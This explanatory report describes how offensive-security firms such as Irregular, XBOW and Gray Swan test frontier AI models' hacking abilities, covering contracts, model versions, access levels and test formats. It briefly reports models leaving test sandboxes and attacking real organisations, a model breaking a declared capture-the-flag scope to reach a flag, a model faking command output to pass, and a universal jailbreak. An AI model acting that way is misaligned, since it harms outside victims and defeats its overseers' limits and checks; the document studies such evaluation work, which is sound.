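# Offensive-security firms that test the hacking abilities of frontier AI models

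## What do offensive-security firms test for AI developers, and which firms do it?

Offensive-security firms break into computer systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Over the past few years, the companies that build the most capable AI models have started hiring these firms to test how well the models can attack computer systems. The developer gives the firm access to a new model, usually before its public release. The firm then tests whether the model can find a flaw in a piece of software, whether it can turn that flaw into a working break-in, and how far it can get on its own in a corporate network with one stolen password.

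AI developers pay offensive-security firms to measure how well their models can hack. In August 2026, The Indian Express described how Irregular, the Israeli company with the best-documented record in this work, usually runs its tests. Irregular's staff instruct the model to carry out a cyberattack, telling it that it is in a safe testing environment and should do whatever is necessary to reach the goal. In some tests the goal is impossible, and the score depends on the techniques the model tries. In others the score depends on how effectively it hacks the target. The work takes days or weeks, depending on the model and the type of test. Irregular then uses the scores to judge how effective the model might be at hacking, and recommends safeguards.

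Developers also run their own hacking tests, but outside firms add experience of attacking real networks and a private stock of test problems. A model may solve a public hacking challenge simply because published solutions were in its training data, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Keeping challenges private reduces that risk.

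### What people confuse it with

In AI, "red teaming" refers to several different jobs, which causes much confusion. The one closest to capability testing is safeguard testing, which measures how hard it is for a user to get forbidden help from a model, while capability testing measures what the model can do without restrictions.

Reflection AI, an American developer, bought both kinds of test for Beam, its first open-weight model (a model whose files anyone can download). The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers both. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in manipulating AI models, ran an automated attacker, Shade, against Beam. Its text-only test on cyber offence measured Beam's willingness to help, and involved no actual hacking. Gray Swan wrote 100 scenarios for it, 54 of them malicious and 46 "dual-use", meaning that a legitimate defender might have reason to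 ask the same thing. Shade made up to 200 attempts at each scenario to talk Beam into answering, and a rubric of five to eight criteria determined whether an answer held enough working detail to count. Irregular tested Beam's skill by giving it private challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking networks and evading detection, and measuring how often it succeeded.

A model's willingness to help with hacking does not show how skilled it is. A model that refuses every harmful request may still be an excellent hacker, and preventing misuse then depends on the refusals holding. A model that agrees to anything may write exploits that do not run. Refusals also spoil capability tests, because a model that declines to attack the target scores lower whatever its skill. For an open-weight model like Beam, the skill figure arguably matters more than the willingness figure, since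 anyone who downloads the files can try to train the refusals away.

The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing at three points for roughly this reason. They test before adding any safety measures, to find the model's maximum capability; after adding them, to see how much they reduce it; and as close to release as possible, because late training can add new abilities. The two sorts of test overlap somewhat, though. Gray Swan also measured whether Beam, running inside a coding agent, gave functionally effective help with offensive tasks, which takes skill as well as willingness. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes the company's platform as testing both models' potential for misuse and their resilience to attack.

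In ordinary penetration testing, human hackers attack the developer's own offices, servers and cloud accounts, and the model may play no part. OpenAI announced in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) that SpecterOps, a firm known for simulating determined intruders, would run continuous attacks across OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production environments. Such tests show whether an intruder could steal the model, but they don't measure how well the model itself can hack.

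Government institutes and nonprofits do similar work, sometimes with the same developers. The main difference is that a testing firm works under contract for the developer whose model it examines. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its mission is to equip governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. In the United States, OpenAI has worked for more than a year with CAISI, a government centre for AI testing, on evaluations that include cyber capabilities. Palisade Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, researches AI's attack capabilities.

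Outside testers also look at many things besides hacking. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports in its survey *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) that the UK institute examined an early snapshot of an Anthropic model for signs of misalignment, such as self-preservation and awareness of being evaluated. So when a developer announces that outside experts tested a model before release, that doesn't necessarily mean any of them measured how well it can hack.

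### The vocabulary of a test

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI or Google, that trains the most capable general AI models. A *testing firm* is a commercial security company that a developer hires to measure what a model can do as an attacker. Irregular is the standard example.

The firm may receive a different version of the model from the one the public will use. It may be a *checkpoint*, a version saved during training, like the early snapshot that Anthropic gave the UK institute in September 2025. It may be a *helpful-only model*, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, so it will try to write a working exploit when the public version would decline. Or it may be a *reduced-safeguard configuration*, in which the developer has switched off some of the public product's misuse filters and monitoring, such as a filter that interrupts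 the model when it starts to write attack code.

The classic exercise is the *capture-the-flag challenge*, or CTF, which comes from hacking contests. The attacker must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. For example, the system might be a small web shop with a faulty login page, where the flag is a string of random characters in the database. CTFs are popular with testers because they can score an attempt unambiguously by checking whether the model produced the flag.

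A *task evaluation* tests one bounded skill. In *A Frontier Fortnight*, a post from late 2025, Irregular gives the example of a model that has to find and exploit a bug in a vulnerable endpoint (an address at which a web service accepts requests) that the testers have pointed out. A *scenario evaluation* requires the model to chain many steps into one realistic operation, such as getting in through a web server, stealing an administrator's password, crossing to an inner network and copying out the customer records. Testers can stage a scenario on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for attack exercises, such as an imitation company with separate internal networks, a mix of machines and realistic security controls. Irregular thought in late 2025 that task evaluations, which had been standard a year earlier, were no longer sufficient because recent models were starting to reach the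 top of the scale. Irregular had a suite of scenario evaluations to offer at the time, but the problem is real, because a test that every new model passes cannot show which model is stronger.

A *harness* is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and records what it does. XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview in two harnesses, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and XBOW's own attack agents. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) treats the two cases separately because tools, prompts and access to a live website materially changed the outcome. *Elicitation* means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to try to get a model's best performance. Examples include giving the model a command line and pwntools, a software library for writing exploits, or letting it try the same challenge ten times. The Frontier Model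 Forum warns that developers have no standard way of doing elicitation, which makes their results difficult to compare.

*Containment* means the technical limits that keep a model from reaching systems outside the test, such as a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) with no internet connection.

A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. Irregular says that OpenAI cited the firm's evaluations in the system card for GPT-5. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards, such as the level that OpenAI calls "High" in cybersecurity.

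### Why developers need the measurement

This market exists mainly because of the capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a safety policy that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and most of these policies tie extra safeguards to a model's capabilities. The Forum compared the cyber thresholds in place in January 2026 and found two recurring concerns: that a model could let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that a model could carry out a whole attack by itself.

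Developers word their cyber thresholds very differently. OpenAI's "High" level applies to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model reaches the higher "Critical" level if it can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, with no human involved. It also reaches that level if it can devise and execute a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Microsoft has four levels, from "Low", where the model can collect public information about threats but cannot meaningfully plan an attack, up to "Critical". A model meets Amazon's threshold if it would materially help a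 moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations, discover new high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta defines its thresholds by outcome, and its first for cyber is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection.

Testers have to run a model against a target to find out whether it meets such a description. The amount of computing power used to train the model can't settle this because, as the Forum notes, more compute does not always mean more risk.

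How much a developer learns from these tests depends on the threshold it has set. Meta's almost describes the test itself. The tester sets up a corporate network, patches everything, switches on multi-factor authentication, and sees whether the model gets through it unaided. Google DeepMind's threshold, as the Forum quotes it, is a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". A simulated network can't measure that harm, so the tester can supply only part of the answer, and the developer has to estimate who would use the model, against whom, and with what result. Most of the thresholds fall between these two and use words like "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what these mean. This gives developers a second reason to hire attackers, because a person who has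 broken into real companies has at least some basis for judging whether a given ability would have saved them a week or five minutes.

The Forum's preliminary consensus is that developers should accumulate evidence from several evaluations, with a testing firm's findings as one part, rather than let a single test decide the matter. It lists abilities that would count as strong indicators if the model performs significantly better at them than the other resources available to an attacker: planning an attack, discovering a new zero-day exploit, developing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. The Forum also acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough.

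### Irregular

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs. Lahav is chief executive and Nevo is chief technology officer. SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025), CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* and The Indian Express all give 2023 as the founding year, and the start-up database Startupim (2026) gives November 2023. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) misleadingly says the pair announced a funding round in 2025 "to found" the company. In September 2025 the company came out of stealth and introduced itself under its present name.

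SiliconANGLE is almost certainly wrong to include GPT-4 among the models whose system cards cite Irregular. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, months before the founding date Startupim gives for Irregular, and the firm's own list has only o3, o4-mini and GPT-5.

Lahav is a former AI researcher. Nevo spent about 12 years in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, according to Globes' *הישראלי שבלב פריצות מודלי ה־AI*. He then founded NeoWize, a company that the firm Oddity bought, and later led a Google Research team that built AI models to detect and predict wildfires. Both men had become well known in international debating competitions, and Nevo was world champion in 2012.

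The company is small, with reported headcounts of 40 (CTech, 2026), roughly 45 (The Indian Express, August 2026) and 50 (Nevo, in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, September 2026). Its founders told CTech that several seven-figure contracts made it profitable in 2025, "almost by accident". Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures led its $80 million funding round in 2025. Globes reported in September 2026 that another round, not yet final, would value the company at $1.5 billion.

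There is good evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used Irregular's services or tools, but not that all three commissioned it to test models. Irregular says it evaluated o3 and o4-mini for OpenAI, then built network simulations to gauge the GPT-5 family, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. It also says it evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Claude 4 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4.5, it says only that Anthropic used SOLVE, a scoring framework Irregular developed, which a developer can apply without Irregular running any tests. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers cited Irregular in a paper on AI cyberattack capabilities and used its platform for the work, but this was research rather than a commission to test a model before release.

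By September 2026 Irregular's relationship with Google had gone further. Nevo told Globes that over the past year Google and OpenAI "have become our clients". He can hardly have meant that the work for OpenAI was new, since CTech had reported a contract in 2025; perhaps he meant a larger or more formal arrangement. Meta has confirmed that Irregular tested its models. Reflection AI's technical report names Irregular and summarises its findings, which is firmer evidence than a client list on a tester's website. Irregular also counts the UK government as a partner in vetting models' cyber capabilities, so commercial and government testing are not entirely separate.

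Besides testing its clients' models, Irregular helps to train them and improves their defensive capabilities, according to Nevo. The company has about 50 people and tests for most of the largest Western developers, so a single mistake can affect all of them. In 2026, one mistake let models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google get out of Irregular's test environment onto the internet, where they attacked or tried to attack real organisations.

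### Other firms

Much less public information is available about firms other than Irregular. Several well-known security companies have some connection with frontier models, but often they aren't testing the models' capabilities for a developer.

| Firm | Documented work | At whose request |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Capability tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Reflection AI | The developers |
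| XBOW | Capability test of Mythos Preview; regular tests of many other models | Anthropic for Mythos Preview; otherwise mainly for XBOW's own product |
| Dreadnode | Testing of Google models including Gemini 3, subject not stated | Google DeepMind |
| SpecterOps | Attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure; use of OpenAI's models as a defender | OpenAI, but no documented capability test of a model |
| Gray Swan | Safeguard, prompt-injection and rule-breaking tests of Beam | Reflection AI |
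| Trail of Bits | Unverified | Unverified |

XBOW comes closest to Irregular's role because it tested a model's attacking skill at a developer's invitation. Ziegler writes that Anthropic asked the company, around March 2026, to help assess a model that Anthropic considered a significant shift in capability. XBOW assigned ten people, who ran the model against open-source applications frozen at versions with known flaws. They also tried it on source code, on software other than websites, which are XBOW's usual targets, and on questions of judgement, such as whether a given script is safe to run against a customer's site. Ziegler does not say whether Anthropic paid for the work.

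XBOW sells a product that runs on models like the ones it tests. Its main benchmark measures whether a model helps XBOW find exploitable flaws in live websites. Ziegler concludes, among other things, that access to the live site matters more than access to the source code, and he adds that providing such access is XBOW's "value proposition". The finding may well be right, and he also published unwelcome ones, such as that Mythos Preview was not the best value for money on XBOW's benchmarks. Still, his account is best read as the report of an informed customer, as is most of XBOW's other testing. XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) compares how well models from several developers, including GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, GLM-5.2, Muse Spark 1.1 and Grok 4.5, perform in offensive security work. *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) praises GPT-5.5 as the most efficient model XBOW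 had tested for finding vulnerabilities and announces that XBOW's customers can now use it.

Dreadnode specialises in offensive security for AI. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, list Dreadnode, Vaultis and Apollo Research among the outside experts with whom Google DeepMind works on "extensive testing and evaluation" of its models, including Gemini 3, but do not say what each one tested. It is reasonable to guess from Dreadnode's specialty that it tested the models' hacking ability.

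SpecterOps has two dealings with OpenAI that could be mistaken for capability tests. It attacks OpenAI's own systems, as described above, and in April 2026 it joined the first cohort of Trusted Access for Cyber, an OpenAI programme that gives vetted defenders access to models with strong cyber skills. Nvidia, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and others were in the same cohort. SpecterOps (2026) describes using that access to improve BloodHound, its tool for mapping how an intruder could move from one account to the next. OpenAI has also mentioned working with SpecterOps on skills training for its models, which would be closer to teaching the models than testing them.

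It is unverified whether any developer has commissioned a capability test from Trail of Bits, a security consultancy well known for its code audits.

Gray Swan worked with the UK and US government institutes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to build a recurring public contest in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent obeys them. Its documented work on Beam is mostly safeguard testing, but one part fits neither category. Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark gives a model tasks it can finish either honestly or by breaking a declared limit, including a capture-the-flag exercise with a fixed scope. Beam stayed within the scope in all five runs where it could find the flag there, but left it in four of the five runs where reaching the flag required leaving it.

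## How is a firm engaged, and which version of the model does it test?

Most public detail about how developers engage testing firms comes from OpenAI and Irregular, and other developers may well do things differently. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), xAI said it had commissioned no independent tests of its model's dangerous capabilities before release. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it had, but preferred not to name the testers.

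### From scope to results

The developer and the firm first have to decide which attacks are worth worrying about. This is called threat modelling, and it involves working out who might attack whom, by what route, and what they would gain. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) treats it as the starting point for designing a test. One of Irregular's scenarios has the model help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get into a production database he isn't allowed to see. According to Irregular's August 2026 post *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm's partners and its own threat modellers had both identified this as an important real-world risk. So developers have some say in what the firm tests.

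How much say a firm has over its tests probably varies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes independent testing as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods to reach a claim about a capability. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) tested OpenAI's o3 model on evasion, simulated network attacks and the exploitation of vulnerabilities.

These agreements seem to have left gaps. In August 2026, after models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of evaluations run by two outside testers, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its approach to third-party testing. The review would cover how OpenAI agrees on scope, how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects of testers on isolation, monitoring and stop conditions. Irregular promised a clearer process for recording each challenge's setup and assumptions.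 Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines could reach the internet.

After signing a non-disclosure agreement, the firm normally sends prompts to the model through an API (a programming interface to the developer's servers) and doesn't receive the model's files. In its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that outside testers of o3 got early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, with a higher query limit than ordinary customers. The longest any tester had continuous access was more than two weeks. OpenAI did not break this down by tester, so Pattern Labs may have had less. In the institute's November 2025 survey, one developer reported that its longest access period was three to five weeks and that it set query quotas according to each tester's needs.

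Caps on queries matter because models get better at hacking when they can keep trying. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges. Raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A tester who runs out of quota before reaching that budget will understate the model's ability.

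A testing firm's main asset is its stock of private challenges, which it exposes whenever it runs them on a model hosted on someone else's servers. The developer in the November survey therefore neither logged nor retained what testers sent and received, though testers shared prompts and responses where both sides had agreed. OpenAI also offers not to log or retain this data on request, but warned in its o3 answers that this isn't always technically possible before a release.

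The firm then runs the tests. Irregular says it runs at least thousands of simulations before a deployment, with a typical turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours. It tests at least two models, the one due for release and a baseline, and often more. It varies the parameters between experiments to cover a range of threats. The baseline is needed because a success rate means little on its own. If a new model solves 40% of a set of challenges, the developer will want to know whether the previous one solved 38% or 5%.

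The Indian Express reported a longer time, days or weeks, but both figures may be right. Irregular may need 72 hours to run one version of a model through an existing suite, and longer for a whole engagement with several checkpoints and perhaps some new challenges. Neither source states this.

The short turnaround limits what the firm can learn. Irregular is a small company, and running three thousand simulations in 72 hours means one every minute and a half, day and night. Some simulations run to hundreds of turns. Irregular says the volume of data makes manual review insufficient, though still necessary. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that testers with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt existing ones, build a custom harness or re-run failed tests. Irregular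 avoids part of this problem by building its suite in advance. But if a new model fails unexpectedly on the third day, the firm has little time to find out whether the model or the test was at fault.

### Reporting, payment and secrecy

The firm reports to the developer, and the developer decides what goes into the system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it publishes excerpts that it and the tester have agreed on or written together, and that it has the final say. Sometimes it writes its own summary instead and shows it to the tester before release. The public record for GPT-5 is about four pages in the system card and a post of a few paragraphs in which Irregular refers readers to those pages. OpenAI reviewed Irregular's assessment for confidentiality and accuracy before it came out.

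OpenAI says that it offers to compensate all its outside assessors, either by paying them directly or by subsidising their use of the model, and that some decline. A few months earlier, in its answers about o3, it had said only that it paid private consultants "in some instances". That may be because many declined, or because the policy later changed. No payment depends on the results, though being paid could still bias an assessor's findings.

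The rules on publication are stricter than the rules on payment. OpenAI has published what it calls illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Under one of them, the tester may use its work for research, teaching and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released to the public by the proposed publication date, and any work the tester produced using such a model.

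Once OpenAI releases a model, the clause about unreleased models no longer makes results from that exact version confidential, although the tester still needs approval to publish them. But the clause explicitly covers unreleased "versions and snapshots" too. OpenAI doesn't normally release its early checkpoints or helpful-only models, so results from those versions, which are often the best evidence of what the model can do, would apparently stay confidential after launch. Under a second, milder excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

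OpenAI says that testers may publish without its approval if they test the public product independently after its release. This is a poor substitute for testing hacking abilities before release, because the public product has all its filters switched on and the decision to release it has already been made.

Under the first of OpenAI's excerpts, a firm also may not disclose the terms of the agreement itself. Irregular's fees are not public, though its founders have mentioned several seven-figure contracts. It is also not public how long the contracts run, who pays if a test damages a third party, how quickly each side must report an incident, or whether the firm may refuse a test it considers unsafe. OpenAI's excerpts cover publication and confidentiality but none of these terms. Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to have published comparable excerpts.

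### Who runs the tests?

"Irregular tested the model" can mean that Irregular ran its own tests on a model the developer let it query, or that Irregular built a set of tests and the developer ran them.

OpenAI's engagements are mostly of the first kind. Irregular says OpenAI asked it to evaluate how GPT-5 handles offensive tasks, and that it tested the model with its internal suite. Its staff then combined the scores with a qualitative assessment of the model's behavior. OpenAI also says Irregular was running the capture-the-flag evaluations that went wrong in 2026.

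There is less evidence for the second arrangement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists, among Anthropic's tests, 23 private capture-the-flag challenges that Anthropic developed with Irregular. The same list includes Cybench and CyberGym, two benchmarks that any developer can run itself. This suggests that Anthropic ran the Irregular challenges too, but doesn't prove it. Irregular says that its evaluation platform is in use and is helping several top developers measure the risks of their systems. Its *CyScenarioBench*, a private suite of scenario evaluations, is already used for some frontier models, but Irregular doesn't say who runs it.

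By 2026 Anthropic was using a mixture of the two. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes external partners who "create and assist in running" some of its tests. In the runs Anthropic investigated, Irregular had supplied the environment, including the fictional target companies, while Anthropic had written the prompt that told the model about its situation. Anthropic also had the transcripts, since it reviewed 141,006 runs from its cyber evaluations.

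A developer that runs the suite itself can repeat it on every checkpoint without giving outsiders access to an unreleased model. But a firm that runs the tests can notice things that the score doesn't show. Irregular saw GPT-5 identify the right path and then fail to take it, sometimes because it judged the path unlikely to work. A developer's staff could notice that too, but they may have less experience of attacks, and the finding would come from the developer alone. A firm that has only written the tests can't vouch for the result. A developer that is given a private suite could also start to train its models towards it, deliberately or not. If the two arrangements are mixed, the person who writes the prompt may not know how the other company has set up the network.

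Even when the firm runs everything, the developer may influence the method. OpenAI now gives testers specific guidance on getting the best performance from its models. It asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent, rather than only in a stripped-down harness. This makes technical sense because GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness used "compaction", which preserves relevant information as a long session fills up the model's memory. A tester who left this out would have underestimated the model. OpenAI's advice therefore tends to raise the measured danger, so it is hard to see as self-serving, at least in this case.

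Sometimes a developer asks outsiders to review its methods but not to run tests. OpenAI did this for its open-weight model gpt-oss. It trained the model further itself to see whether an attacker could get it to OpenAI's "High" level in areas such as biology or cyber. Few organisations outside the largest developers have the equipment to repeat that training, so OpenAI gave outside assessors several weeks to review its approach and results. Their comments led to changes in the final procedure.

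### Which version the firm receives

A score for "GPT-5" or "Mythos 5" may come from a version that no customer will ever use. Testing such a version can be reasonable, because some versions are better for measuring skill and others for measuring what the public will get. But readers can misjudge the model if they mistake one kind of version for the other.

Further training may make an early checkpoint better at hacking, so its score can understate the ability of the released product. But the developer may not have trained it to refuse harmful requests yet, in which case it will do things for a tester that the released version would refuse to do for a customer. Developers provide checkpoints mainly because testing takes time. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly over a test period of 20 business days, so a longer and more careful test may describe an outdated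 version. The developer can also supply the launch candidate, as OpenAI did for o3, but this solves the problem only if the firm has time to repeat its tests.

Testing the final model with all its safeguards on shows what an ordinary user can do with it. The score usually underestimates the model's skill, because the model may refuse a task or a classifier (a separate filter that looks for forbidden content) may interrupt it halfway through an attack. OpenAI therefore recommends that reports state how many attempts were spoiled by refusals. The score also stops being a guide to misuse once somebody finds a way around the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's expert testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got forbidden cyber content out of the model across the malicious requests OpenAI had given them.

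In a reduced-safeguard configuration, the developer removes some of these obstacles. Anthropic has been unusually specific about which ones it removed. The models in the runs it investigated in July 2026 had no misuse classifiers and none of the monitoring that normally protects the public product, but they still had their safety training and were not helpful-only versions. Such a test overstates what a customer could do, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour it found. The test can still understate the model's skill, because a model with safety training may decline a step or break off an attack, and the tester then has to work out whether it was unable or unwilling to continue.

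The meaning of "reduced-safeguard" varies, so two firms could both report results "with reduced safeguards" after testing quite different things. The UK institute disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers when it tested the model in July 2026. OpenAI uses the same general phrase for Irregular's runs but doesn't specify which safeguards were missing.

A helpful-only version usually comes closest to showing a model's full abilities, but it overstates what the public can get from the released product, perhaps by a lot. It is still the most relevant version for some threats, such as a thief who steals the model's files and trains the refusals away. A helpful-only score could also be too low, because the developer makes this version in a separate round of training and its skills may not exactly match those of the final release. A weak harness will also lower its score, as it would for any other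 version.

Developers have reason to be careful with helpful-only models because, as Charnock and colleagues note, a malicious evaluator could use one for help with a real cyberattack. OpenAI says it gives testers public or production-ready models by default, and helpful-only models under stricter security when an evaluation needs them.

It isn't entirely clear which versions Irregular has received. For o3, OpenAI reported that outside testers had between them used the standard API, an API without safety filters, and a helpful-only or base model (one without the later training that makes it refuse), but it did not say which testers used which version. For GPT-5, it said that organisations testing cybersecurity and biosafety had models both with and without safety mitigations. These organisations presumably included Irregular. "Without mitigations" might mean only that the filters were off,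 or that the model was helpful-only.

### Access levels

People have lacked a common vocabulary for comparing engagements. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define what that means in practice. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels, which combine access to the model, information about it, and time.

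| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Query it and read its outputs and reasoning; use checkpoints and helpful-only versions; switch classifiers on or off | System prompt, available tools, topics in the training data, description of safeguards, general statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also train it on the tester's own data; see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words; see how the classifiers respond | Also detailed internal test methods and the settings under which the model runs | At least 20 business days |
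| AL3, "white-box" | Also read and alter its internal states; choose the objective for further training; inspect the classifiers directly | Also full internal test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Deeper levels of access allow more accurate tests. Training the model further can bring out abilities that its safety training hides. With access to probabilities, a tester can estimate how often a model would give a certain answer without asking it hundreds of times, but can also work out the model's size and architecture, which developers regard as trade secrets. The authors think AL1 might be enough for a minor update, AL2 for a release with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They consider AL2 clearly within developers' reach today.

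The levels are rather coarse for hacking tests. AL1 includes checkpoints, helpful-only models and models without classifiers, so readers can't tell from the level which of these the firm tested, and the version tested can change the result completely.

In terms of model access, the documented engagements by testing firms all seem to belong in AL1. OpenAI's testers queried o3 and GPT-5 with and without safeguards. Anthropic's models ran without classifiers in Irregular's environment in 2026, although "external access" doesn't quite fit these tests because Anthropic partly ran them itself. No public evidence shows that any developer has let a testing firm train a closed model further, or look inside one, to measure its hacking ability. Charnock and colleagues report that nobody has yet piloted white-box access for external evaluators on closed models. Reflection AI's Beam is different because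 it is an open-weight model, and anyone who has its files can do nearly everything on the AL3 list. Whether Irregular did any of this is not public.

Most of the documented cases gave evaluators less time than even AL1 calls for, which is twenty business days, or four weeks. For the longest access to o3, OpenAI chose "more than two weeks" in the survey rather than the next option, "more than three weeks". Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer that reported three to five weeks in November 2025 may have met the standard. Irregular's figure of 48 to 72 hours is a turnaround time and may not cover the whole period of access, so it doesn't show whether the standard was met.

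### The risks of giving access

Developers are reluctant to go further partly because of security concerns. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to map the risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, mainly through three workshops in late 2025. Google supported the project, and its contributors included Omer Nevo of Irregular, so the framework draws on the views of both the developers and the testers who would use it.

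Its centrepiece is a grid of eight kinds of access and eight kinds of risk. Most of the combinations are rated high, medium or low, where "high" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access. Querying the model, the kind of access that testing firms normally have, is rated high for only one risk, finding ways around the model's safeguards. It is rated medium for theft, because someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation on them. The ability to alter the model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall. For the test results themselves, accidental exposure is rated high, which is relevant to a small firm that holds unpublished findings about several competing developers' models.

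The grid's three access levels differ slightly from those Charnock and colleagues defined. Hurel and colleagues put the model's raw reasoning and its system prompt in AL2, while the original taxonomy has both in AL1, so the same engagement could be assigned different levels under the two definitions. Irregular's remark that GPT-5 sometimes "didn't believe the path would work" suggests that the firm saw at least some of the model's reasoning. If so, the level assigned to its own work could also depend on which definitions are used.

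Hurel and colleagues also recommend clauses for contracts with testers. Access should expire on a fixed date, the tester should destroy its data afterwards, and each side should have to notify the other of incidents. A tester that discovers a dangerous capability should have to report it to the developer within a set number of hours. It is not public whether Irregular's contracts contain these clauses.

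RUSI's framework covers what people might do with access to a model, by intent or by accident, and deliberately leaves out what the model might do by itself. Its category "environment and scaffolding" includes network access for the model, but that row has no rating for "weaponisation", the use of the model's abilities to do real-world harm. RUSI published the framework in May 2026. According to Anthropic, the first attack by one of its models on a real organisation from inside a test had happened in April.

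## What tasks and simulated networks do the firms use?

A testing firm can measure hacking skill with anything from a written quiz to an attack on a real phone. More realistic tests give better evidence of what a model could do to a real victim, but they are harder to build and grade. Most public detail about these tests comes from Irregular.

### Question sets, CTFs and simulated networks

In a question set, the model receives a written question, often multiple-choice, and succeeds if it answers correctly. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* recommends this format for checking whether a model knows something or refuses to help, but describes it as usually insufficient for measuring attack skills. A model can guess the right answer or find it by ruling out the others. It can also get 90% of a procedure right, make a mistake at the last step, and score zero.

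In a CTF challenge, the model usually gets access to a server that runs vulnerable code, and it succeeds if it produces the flag. This shows whether it can carry out an attack, at least in a narrow area. But contest organisers write challenges for human competitors, and some of the challenges have little to do with attacking anything. CSAW, a long-running contest that several groups have used to test AI models, included a challenge to find a path through a maze stored in a neural network. Solving it takes programming skill but doesn't demonstrate a dangerous capability.

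Published challenges can also end up in a model's training data. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* describes a test in which a model had to extract a flag from a file. The model passed by writing a command and its expected output, including the correct flag, without running the command. Scores on Cybench, a widely used public set of challenges, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Irregular warns that contamination can distort such figures, so some of that rise may come from memorization.

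A network simulation has several machines instead of one. The model gets an objective, such as reaching a protected server, and must find out for itself what else is on the network and how to reach the objective. Some simulations test a single skill, such as moving from one machine to the next, and others test a whole attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built two large ones. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. With a long chain of steps, testers can see how far a model gets even if it never finishes. A basic simulation has no employees to deceive and no defenders who might notice the intruder and lock it out.

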